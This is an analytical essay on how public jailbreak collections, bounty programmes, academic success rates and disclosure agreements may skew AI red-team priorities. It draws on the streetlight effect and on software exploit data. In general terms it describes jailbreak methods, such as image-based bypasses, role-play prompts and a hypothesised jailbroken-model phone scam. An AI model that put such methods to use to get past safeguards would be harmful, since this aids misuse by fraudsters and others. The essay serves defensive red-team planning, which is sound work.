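# Do Publicly Visible Jailbreaks Mislead AI Red Teams? The Streetlight Effect in Setting Test Priorities

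## Jailbreaks, red teaming and the streetlight effect

A jailbreak is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards to obtain help its developer wants it to refuse. Before releasing a model, developers look for jailbreaks through red teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also collect jailbreaks that outsiders publish or report to them. Testing time is limited, so developers have to decide how much those jailbreaks should guide their red teaming.

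A red team might have 1,000 hours before a launch and a folder of public jailbreaks. It can replay the jailbreaks against the new model and try variations on each. It can instead work from guesses about people who publish nothing, such as a criminal group with good programmers. Or it can stop testing prompts for a while and check whether anyone at the company would notice a misuser and close the account. The 1,000 hours are realistic, since outside testers spent more than that on a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, before the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They found no jailbreak of the broadest kind, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek.

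The folder is a good guide if its attacks resemble those of capable malicious actors, meaning people who intend harm and have the skill, time or money to pursue it seriously. But these people may use different methods and keep them secret.

### What an attacker has to get past

The term "safeguards" covers every layer of protection against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Access controls limit who can use a model or its riskier abilities. Monitoring means checking past use for suspicious patterns, and a developer that finds misuse can ban the account. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring among Fable 5's defences against cyberattack. No single layer is perfect, and the company relies on the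 combination.

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock, so a report that "the model has been jailbroken" could mean that the attacker gained one harmless answer or a whole class of dangerous ones. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. The company tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier only within that margin, so the attacker obtains nothing dangerous.

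A jailbreak's breadth is also distinct from how easily someone could obtain it, and Anthropic scores the two separately. A technique that is all over the internet can unlock almost none of the requests a model would normally refuse, while one that takes months of specialist work to find can unlock many. A collection of whatever is easiest to find will contain many techniques of the first kind and perhaps none of the second.

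### How developers learn of attacks

Public posts come from hobbyists, security researchers and people who enjoy breaking things together. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of such people, describes the community in late 2022 and early 2023. It notes that many of the techniques its participants demonstrated had already stopped working on the most popular models, partly because the community worked so openly that developers could fix the vulnerabilities. Public posts also include claims that need checking. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

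Bounty submissions come from security researchers who follow the developer's rules and are paid by the developer, so the rules influence what they submit. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of the model.

Commissioned tests are run by people the developer employs or has invited. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* when a reported jailbreak led to the model's suspension. It lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and internal teams as testers, and puts their combined work at thousands of hours. The US military spoke of "red teams" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security borrowed the idea. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer,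 Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and complains that the term has become very loose in AI. *Reality Check* (2025) sorts AI red teaming by who or what attacks: skilled professionals, members of the public under controlled conditions, or software that generates the attacks.

Academic papers on red teaming come from university and company researchers and mostly concern automated methods. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gathered 228 published pieces of red-teaming work, of which 190 described automated methods and 38 described manual ones. Some researchers publish their prompts in full, but others withhold them to prevent misuse, so readers may see only part of a published attack.

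The developer's own logs cover every user, and they are the only channel through which an attacker can inform the developer without wishing to. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, even though the requirement loses it some customer goodwill. The logs help only if a classifier or an analyst picks out the right conversation.

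A visible attack is one that has come through any of these channels. An unseen attack is one that exists or that somebody could build, but that no defender knows about. A hypothesised attack is a red team's explicit written guess at an unseen attack, with an actor, a goal and a method.

To estimate from the folder how common a kind of attack is, we need its visibility rate, the probability that the developer learns of an attack of that kind. Suppose the folder holds 90 attacks of one kind and 10 of another. If developers learn of nine in ten attacks of the first kind but only one in ten of the second, then about 100 of each exist, and the imbalance in the folder reflects only differences in how often people disclose them. Nobody knows the real rates, so people can look at the same folder and disagree about what it shows.

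### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to see instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke. In *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) dates the earliest known printed version to 24 May 1924, in the Boston Herald. A policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square at midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill. The man lost it on Atlantic Avenue but is searching the square because "the light's better up here". In later tellings he is drunk and has lost his keys. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the theory of research in 1964, in *The Conduct of Inquiry*. He called it the principle of the drunkard's search and complained that it spoiled much of the work in behavioural science. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, classes the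 effect as an observational bias and warns scientists against studying things because they are easy to study.

The streetlight effect has already appeared in red teaming. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers recruited from crowdworking sites or at live events had little time and tended to focus on harms that were easy to elicit. Harms that were harder to elicit may have gone completely untested. Subject-matter experts with fewer time limits explored different risks in more depth.

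Three other errors resemble the streetlight effect but have different causes. One is availability bias, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Accounting for Availability Biases in Information Visualization* (2016) gives the example of a news report of a plane crash making flying feel more dangerous. Similarly, a red-team lead who has read a week of headlines about one jailbreak might conclude that attackers everywhere are using it.

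Anchoring is an error in judging size, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. It could easily affect ratings of software flaws, since the standard severity score rests on human judgements and affects how fast a company must patch. An analyst who sees a vendor's score of 9 before forming her own view may well end up near 9. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) did not test for anchoring, but 85% of the evaluators it surveyed thought the scoring inconsistent, so anchoring could well be influencing scores.

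Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the cases that remain as representative of all cases. Someone who judged the jailbreaks of early 2023 by the few that still work would think the typical one was very hard to fix, because that sample leaves out the ones that were easily fixed.

The man in Copley Square knows where his money is, so he makes none of these mistakes. A red team could likewise hold accurate beliefs about hidden attackers and still spend its time on public jailbreaks because testing them reliably produces findings.

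The folder may also shape what the testers look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, using the same attacking program and varying only its instructions. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, and those that explicitly defined the harm with lower ones. Attacks succeeded more often with very broad or very specific targets than with targets in between. The attackers were language models rather than people, and a higher success rate doesn't show that they found anything new. Still, the researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and a folder of examples is a kind of instruction.

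### When information makes people search worse

The economics working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the streetlight effect can arise among rational people with accurate data, although it is usually described as a lapse of judgement.

In the model, several agents choose among projects over two periods. Each project has a low value L, a medium value M or a high value H. The agents know the probability of each value but not which projects have it. They choose in turn. At the end of the first period everyone learns the values of the chosen projects, and in the second period each agent can stay, switch to the best project found so far or try a new one. Any number of agents can share a project, and each collects its full value.

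When the agents start with no information, all projects look alike to them, so they lose nothing by spreading out. If there are A projects, each with probability p of a high payoff, and enough agents to cover them all, the group finds a high-payoff project with probability 1 − (1 − p)^A.

Now suppose everybody learns at the start that one particular project pays M. An agent who explores gives up M and gets E, the average payoff of an unknown project. In return she has a chance p of finding a high project, which would earn her H − M more in the second period. She stays with the known project if

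M − E > p(H − M).

The paper gives an example in which this holds. Five agents face five projects, each of which pays 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so exploring one instead of taking the known 6 loses 2.4 now and gains 1.8 later. Everyone therefore takes the 6 twice and ends with 12, and nobody finds a 15. Without the information, each agent would have averaged about 14.6, and the group would have had a 67% chance of finding a 15. The explorer bears the whole loss of 2.4 herself, while her exploring would bring each of the five agents an average gain of 1.8, or 9 in total.

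The trap arises only when high payoffs are rare, but not too rare. People explore anyway if high payoffs are common, and if there are almost none, staying put is also the right choice for the group.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then tried the game on 180 people, mostly students, in online sessions run from Vienna in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems: topazes (60% of mountains), rubies (20%) and diamonds (20%). Each participant played 20 rounds, for 720 group rounds in total. Players started with no information in 240 of these rounds and saw what one mountain held in the other 480.

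| Gem shown at the start | Rounds | Effect compared with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz (low value) | 120 | No significant effect on group earnings |
| Ruby (medium value) | 240 | Group earnings about 5% lower; share of unknown mountains explored down 38.6 percentage points; chance of finding a diamond, where one existed, down 56% |
| Diamond (high value) | 120 | Group earnings up 44.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the maximum possible |

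The two losses in the ruby rounds differ greatly in size. A group that tracked only its earnings would have seen a 5% dip, which it might have dismissed, and would not have known about the diamonds it missed. A red team that counts successful attacks has much the same problem, because its count leaves out the vulnerabilities it failed to find.

The paper also looks for the pattern in medical genetics, using records on 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019. Where researchers had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than where all the early leads were weak, and it came 2.8 years later on average. Researchers studying Tangier disease, a cholesterol disorder, followed a moderate lead from 1982 and found the gene responsible only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, early leads were poor, and researchers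 looked more widely and found the gene by 1991. Early leads are not randomly distributed across diseases, but the result held in a check using genes that humans share with mice, which are cheaper to study and so attract research first.

A red team can get stuck on public jailbreaks when one of them works on the new model and produces something mildly bad. The finding is real and looks good in a report, and the team is tempted to try twenty variations of it. The team is less likely to get stuck if every public jailbreak in its collection fails, because it then has no reason to keep working on them.

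The comparison with red teaming is imperfect. Attackers change their methods, whereas mountains do not react to being searched, and a red team wants to find all the serious vulnerabilities, not just the best one. The players also could not coordinate, while a manager who controls all 1,000 hours can assign half the team to look elsewhere. The free-riding in the experiment more closely resembles the situation of separate developers and researchers who can all reuse each other's published attacks. Competition reduced the fall in exploration to about 20 percentage points when no more than three players could profit from the same mountain, and the effect disappeared when only one could.

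Searching under the streetlight also has some merit. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's blog post, points out that the dark area is far too large to search blindly, and that scientists, unlike the drunkard, can build better equipment. Red teams could likewise test their tools on known jailbreaks before using them to look for attacks nobody has seen.

The red team can get three kinds of advice on how to spend its 1,000 hours. The first is to start from visible jailbreaks, on the grounds that they demonstrably work and real attackers will probably use what is already available. The second is to spend most of the time on hypothesised attacks, on the grounds that capable malicious actors hide their best methods, so the folder of visible jailbreaks leaves out the attacks that matter most. The third is to test the whole system, from account sign-up to monitoring and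 bans, rather than choose between collections of prompts. The argument for this is that some prompt will always get through and the harm depends on what happens next.

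## What gets jailbreaks published or paid for

An attack enters a developer's collection only if someone thinks of it, gets it to work, sees some benefit in sharing it and finds a place to share it. Hobbyists, academics and bounty hunters seek different benefits, so they share different attacks. Someone using an attack to commit fraud gains nothing by sharing it, since the developer would then block it.

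### Hobbyists

Most of the 28 people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* attacked models for fun and in their own time. Many were curious, many worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the weaknesses, and many mentioned social credit. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales, and about 100,000 people saw the result on Twitter.

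Some of the jailbreakers treated it as a game and tried, for example, to get a model to suggest cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead or give a recipe for methamphetamine. A screenshot of such an answer is funny or shocking even if nobody checks whether the recipe works. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. A three-week attack that produced an accurate but dull laboratory protocol would have taken too long for them and would not have interested their audience.

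The interviewers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each for more names. They defined the activity as non-malicious and openly shared, and acknowledged that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why people publish jailbreaks, but not of what other attackers do.

Professional testers drew on the same posts. One told the interviewers that their team had begun with a framework from academic research, then started over and copied what Twitter users were doing. At least in that period, a developer who heard of a technique from both the internet and a professional red team may have had only one source.

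Far more people try to get around a refusal than post about it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, about a quarter of them reported having tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give. Of these, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with some giving more than one reason.

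About 36% of the adults in the initial screening used a chatbot weekly, so the result implies that roughly one UK adult in eleven had tried. The figure is self-reported and counts attempts, some of which may have failed. Still, people who want specific information have little reason to post their methods once they have it, so public jailbreak collections will contain few of them.

### What the prompt collections contain

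Researchers have built large collections of jailbreaks from public posts and chat logs. The best known date from 2023 and 2024, so they are outdated as a guide to what works on today's models, but they show which jailbreaks each collection method finds.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They used 14 sources across Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. Of the prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts (79%) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

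The researchers mostly relied on labels such as "jailbreak" that users or websites had attached to the prompts. On Discord, they searched for communities associated with the word "ChatGPT" and inspected the 20 with the most members. They would have missed a small group that traded methods privately under another name.

Many of the posts were also less versatile than their labels suggested. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data and confirmed only about 900 as universal. They set aside 1,036 prompts from a single website, which were mostly long role-playing scenarios for obtaining explicit content. Red teams can learn a good deal from this material about what hobbyists want from a chatbot, but little about fraud or weapons.

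Piet and colleagues combined the 900 with other material to study how jailbreaks change. Most of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset come from a simulation, although they describe the dataset as ten months of real user interactions. For the simulation, they took 76 jailbreaks from a website where visitors voted on which ones worked, and used archived copies of the site to track the votes through 2023. For each day they drew ten at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, on the assumption that users would choose the same way. They attached a random harmful request to each.

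The real conversations in the dataset came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and almost all of them are harmless. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 conversations. They would have preferred traffic from a large AI company, but privacy restrictions ruled that out.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own labels largely fixed this, and they concluded that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly. That may well be true of jailbreaks that people vote for on a public website, but the simulation can't measure how fast private methods change. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

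Chat logs better reflect the attacks that nobody chose to publish. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged from two public sets of logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with only light safety training. They labelled the tactics in about 200 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to label the rest.

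This produced 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. Using the same method, they found only 510 distinct tactics in 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, and they concluded that the logs were much more varied. Part of the gap may come from sample size, since the logs supplied 25 times as many prompts, with about the same number of tactics per prompt.

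The filters also excluded attacks spread over several messages and attacks disguised well enough to escape the moderation filter. Both are among the attacks that would most interest a red team, because a capable malicious actor would have good reason to try them.

### Academics and the success rate

Academic researchers need results that reviewers can compare with earlier work, so they usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a method gets a harmful answer. A judge, often another AI model, decides which answers count as harmful. Reporting this rate encourages methods that reliably find one successful attack per request, even if they find nothing else.

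Jiang and colleagues measured how much the usual success rate leaves out. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, their own method succeeded on 93% of test requests and a rival called AutoDAN on 89%. They then looked for up to five different successful attacks on each request among 30 candidates, and averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five. Their method scored 88% and AutoDAN 19%. A method that always found one attack and never a second would score 20%, so AutoDAN was finding only one weakness per request. The two methods look almost equal by the usual measure, although a red team would learn far more from Jiang and colleagues' method.

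*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, argues in its abstract that too much of the literature is about worst-case attackers with advanced optimisation methods, with little thought about whether the jailbreaks matter for safety. It also argues that researchers have mostly ignored attackers who use multi-turn conversations, though it calls such attackers very common. The abstract gives no counts, but Jiang and colleagues and Piet and colleagues both left multi-turn conversations out of their collections, which fits the complaint. Piet and colleagues did so because single-turn attacks are simpler to study and most available datasets contain them.

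According to the talk, a success rate may also be an artefact of the benchmark. Developers have made models less judgemental, so a model may now answer a question that an older benchmark still lists as forbidden. The researcher then records a successful attack, though the developer considers the answer normal. The early tests had a related problem, because their lists of forbidden topics mixed very different levels of danger. When Shen and colleagues tried jailbreaks on six models in 2023, political lobbying had the highest success rate, at 86%, and legal opinions came second, at 79%. OpenAI's usage policy covered both at the time, but a high average that includes them is weak evidence that jailbroken models will help with serious crime.

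### A bypass is not yet help

Even when the topic is dangerous, the attacker has to be able to use the answer. A model that has stopped refusing may still give vague advice or get a crucial step wrong. It may also offer ten suggestions of which two work, and a novice can't tell which two. An expert might be able to, but then she is supplying the judgement she wanted from the model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a lower score for uplift, meaning how much further the model takes an attacker than the tools already available, if the output is unreliable and sorting it takes expertise.

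Automated judges usually check much less than this. Jiang and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether an attack succeeded, while Piet and colleagues used tools that detect toxic content. Such tools can detect answers that look harmful, but they don't test whether the instructions would work.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022. They found that the evaluation systems lacked criteria for individual questions, which led to misleading conclusions about how effective the attacks were. When they wrote scoring guidelines for each harmful question, the variance between evaluators' scores fell by at least 76%, so much of the earlier disagreement came from the scoring and not from the attacks. Agreement among evaluators does not prove that an answer would be useful to a criminal.

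A capable malicious actor would choose jailbreaks differently from an academic. A technique that works once in three tries but doesn't degrade the answers would look weak in a paper. But an attacker who can try again could find it more useful than one that works nine times in ten and produces nonsense.

### What bounty hunters are paid for

Bounty programmes check more carefully whether a jailbreak produces useful answers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. The programme runs all year, but participants have to apply, and Anthropic grades their submissions against an internal rubric at its own discretion.

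Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five biology safety questions. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

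The terms also favour a single prompt over several. In its July 2025 round, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten questions and $10,000 for answering them with several prompts. An attacker needs the answer to her own question and can open as many chats as it takes, so she has no reason to care about the difference. A narrow jailbreak that gave her that answer might earn a bounty hunter nothing, so a sensible bounty hunter would not spend weeks looking for one.

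The rewards have risen over time. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round and up to $25,000 when it tested new classifiers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The increase could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that the companies now value them more. The rounds also differed in what they covered, so the amounts alone don't show why the rewards rose.

### Reports that only one developer sees

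Participants in both biology programmes sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets them reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's April 2026 terms applied its agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that such agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They accept that a jailbreak made public before the developer fixes it can do harm. But they object that the agreements last indefinitely, that the companies grade their own weaknesses by unpublished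 rubrics, and that it isn't clear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

The rules for ordinary security flaws are different. If a flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks the researcher to report it separately to each organisation. Anthropic also supports publishing these flaws if the researcher agrees the timing with the company.

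Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much closer to these rules. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the model's suspension, reasoning that biological risks are no less severe than cyber risks.

| Programme | Highest reward | Who can submit | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Findings fall under a non-disclosure agreement |
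| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Only the programme's existence and their own part in it |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, as described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | None | Anyone | The findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic; they may also tell other affected developers |

Three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and that the buttons don't let users describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak,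 with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

A developer that pays a bounty for a jailbreak knows about it, but every other developer whose models it works on may be unaware of it. Developers may share some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

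The agreements may also deter some skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online comments on OpenAI's bounty, including one from a person who worked on such problems but was reluctant to sign. Someone who refuses to sign can post the jailbreak publicly or keep quiet. Posting a dangerous jailbreak is reckless, so a responsible researcher is most likely to keep quiet about the worst ones. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows how many reports developers lose this way.

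Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, they want an independent clearing house that passes each report to every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. It depends on developers choosing to take part.

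### Correcting for what stays hidden

If a developer knew the visibility rate of each kind of attack, it could correct for all this with a simple division:

estimated number of attacks = number seen ÷ visibility rate.

Suppose 100 attacks exist against a model. Eighty are shareable, meaning that they are quick to try and make a good screenshot, and the developer learns of half of them. The other 20 are expert operations, and the developer learns of only one in twenty. On average, it learns of 40 shareable attacks and 1 expert operation. Expert operations are 20% of all attacks but only 2.4% (1 in 41) of those the developer knows about. Dividing each count by the fraction the developer learns of (40 / 0.5 and 1 / 0.05) recovers the true numbers, 80 and 20.

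But the developer has to guess the rates, and a small error in a low rate makes a big difference:

| Guessed visibility rate of expert operations | Estimated number of expert operations | Estimated share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.05 (the true rate) | 20 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 56% |

Experts could be a minor concern or the main one, depending on the guess. Collecting more hobbyist jailbreaks would not show which, because the estimate for experts is based on a single case.

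The developer could roughly estimate how often shareable attacks appear online by checking how many of those in its own logs have been posted. This check is much less reliable for expert operations, because a well-disguised attack may go unrecognised in the logs.

The estimate also depends on luck. If each of the 20 expert operations has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, the developer sees exactly one only 38% of the time. It sees none 36% of the time, and then it estimates that there are zero, whatever discovery rate it assumes. Even with 58 expert operations, it would have about a 5% chance of seeing none.

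## The case for anchoring on visible jailbreaks

A developer that cannot estimate how many attacks it is missing still has to plan its 1,000 hours of testing. One option is to start with the attacks it knows about. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Attackers take the cheapest method that works.
2. Public methods are the cheapest, and they reach the most people.
3. A developer can reproduce, measure and fix a known attack, whereas a hypothesis can absorb effort without end.
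4. Visible attacks should therefore have first claim on testing time.

The argument holds even if public jailbreaks aren't ingenious, because a fraudster who finds a working one on a forum has no reason to spend three weeks inventing another. Thousands of other people can find the same post.

### Simple attacks often work

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as the gradient-based attacks that academic researchers have focused on, and sometimes better. In a gradient-based attack, a program uses the model's internal calculations to find an input that produces a chosen answer. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model,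 which most commercial systems don't give. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on forums than the text these programs produce.

In one operation, the testers tried various techniques on a model that accepts both pictures and text. It usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when the same kind of request came through a picture.

This is good evidence of what works for a professional tester, but criminals may choose differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked at 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled an AI phishing detector. Their creators had used simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo. That is more direct evidence about attackers, although it concerns a different kind of AI system.

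However, simple attacks are not always visible. In another operation, the Microsoft team imagined a scammer who wanted to automate phone fraud. They jailbroke a language model so that it would go along with the scam, then connected it to ordinary speech software so that it could talk to a victim. Every part was simple, but the team had hypothesised the attack themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to put simple techniques first, but they also recommend starting from the harm that an attack might cause and working backwards to the ways of causing it. A team that followed this advice would not begin with public jailbreaks.

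### The work-averse attacker

Software security has much longer records of real attacks than AI does. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) used them to test the idea that attackers keep using an old exploit, a working attack on a vulnerability, for as long as it is profitable, because building a new one is expensive. Most security planning instead assumes that an attacker will eventually use every vulnerability available.

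In their model, an attacker has an exploit that works on a fraction θ of N computers. As owners install patches, the number still open to attack after time t falls to

Nθe^(−λt),

where λ is the patching rate. If owners patch 90% of the computers in the first six months, half are safe after about 55 days, and 1% are still vulnerable after a year. One per cent of a million computers is 10,000, which may be enough to keep the attacker in business.

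A new exploit costs C to build. It earns r per computer and works on an additional fraction Δθ of all computers. If δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later, the best time to bring in the new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N],

as long as the expression in square brackets is at least 1. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and less long if it earns more per computer or works on many computers that the old one could not reach. An exploit for the same version of the same software reaches no new computers, so the attacker has little reason to build it. If exploits cost next to nothing, there is no reason to wait, and attackers behave as traditional security planning assumes.

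The researchers tested the model on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, about 2.3 million observations in all. In every category of software, the later attack most often used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred vulnerabilities that took little engineering to exploit.

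The model fits Internet Explorer 7 well, even though attackers used two different vulnerabilities in that version. The published code for one exploit was a lightly edited copy of the other, so the additional exploit took almost no work.

The evidence has limits. Allodi and colleagues collected the data in 2013, and their regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Attackers may reuse exploits because very few people can write new ones, rather than to avoid work. The researchers think this is unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not rule it out.

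The finding about 1,000 days is also hard to apply to AI models. An old software exploit keeps working because millions of owners patch at different speeds. But when a developer updates the classifiers on a model it hosts, every user gets the new version at once. A public jailbreak could stop working as a result, and even attackers who avoid effort would have to find another.

### Few vulnerabilities are ever exploited

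Attackers ignore most of the vulnerabilities open to them, as we would expect if they were trying to save effort. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, combined records from four networks of attack sensors. Since July 2016, the sensors had recorded attacks on 12,243, or 6.4%, of the 192,035 software vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA estimates that attackers have used under 4% of known vulnerabilities. It keeps a list of the ones it knows they have used, and its *BOD 22-01* directs federal agencies to fix these first. The list held 1,484 vulnerabilities at the end of 2025, after growing by 245 during the year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026).

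Companies need this kind of guidance because the typical company fixes only about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Jacobs and colleagues helped build, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its third version uses 1,477 pieces of information about each vulnerability, including its age, the software affected and whether anyone has published code for exploiting it.

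Jacobs and colleagues compared EPSS with simpler rules, using the attacks recorded in December 2022. They measured efficiency (the share of patched vulnerabilities that attackers went on to target) and coverage (the share of targeted vulnerabilities that the rule would have patched). Metasploit, in the last row, is a public toolkit of ready-made exploits.

| What the company patches | Share of all vulnerabilities | Efficiency | Coverage |
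|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with a standard severity score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Vulnerabilities with an EPSS probability of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Vulnerabilities on CISA's list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Vulnerabilities with an exploit in Metasploit | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

The Metasploit result supports starting from public jailbreaks, because it suggests that attackers favor attacks that are ready to use. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) calls these attacks "commodified" and distinguishes them from attacks that need some engineering by the attacker. A vulnerability with a commodified attack in Metasploit was about nine times as likely to be targeted as one that only had a very high severity score.

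But 85% of the vulnerabilities that attackers targeted that month had no exploit in Metasploit, and 94% were not on CISA's list. A company that patched only the vulnerabilities on CISA's list would have spent its time fairly well but missed nearly all the ones under attack. EPSS did much better because it combines many clues to predict attacks on vulnerabilities that nobody has yet confirmed as exploited. A red team could do the equivalent by studying what successful jailbreaks have in common and using that to predict others.

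Publication also doesn't guarantee use. Jacobs and colleagues found published exploit code for 24,133 vulnerabilities, about twice the number for which the sensors recorded attacks. At least 49% of the vulnerabilities with public code therefore had no recorded attack in those six and a half years. So a jailbreak that a developer finds in its logs, used in a real fraud attempt, is better evidence of what attackers want than one it has only seen on a forum. Similarly, MITRE, the non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, has analysed the weaknesses behind 182 exploited vulnerabilities separately from those that developers and researchers report most often.

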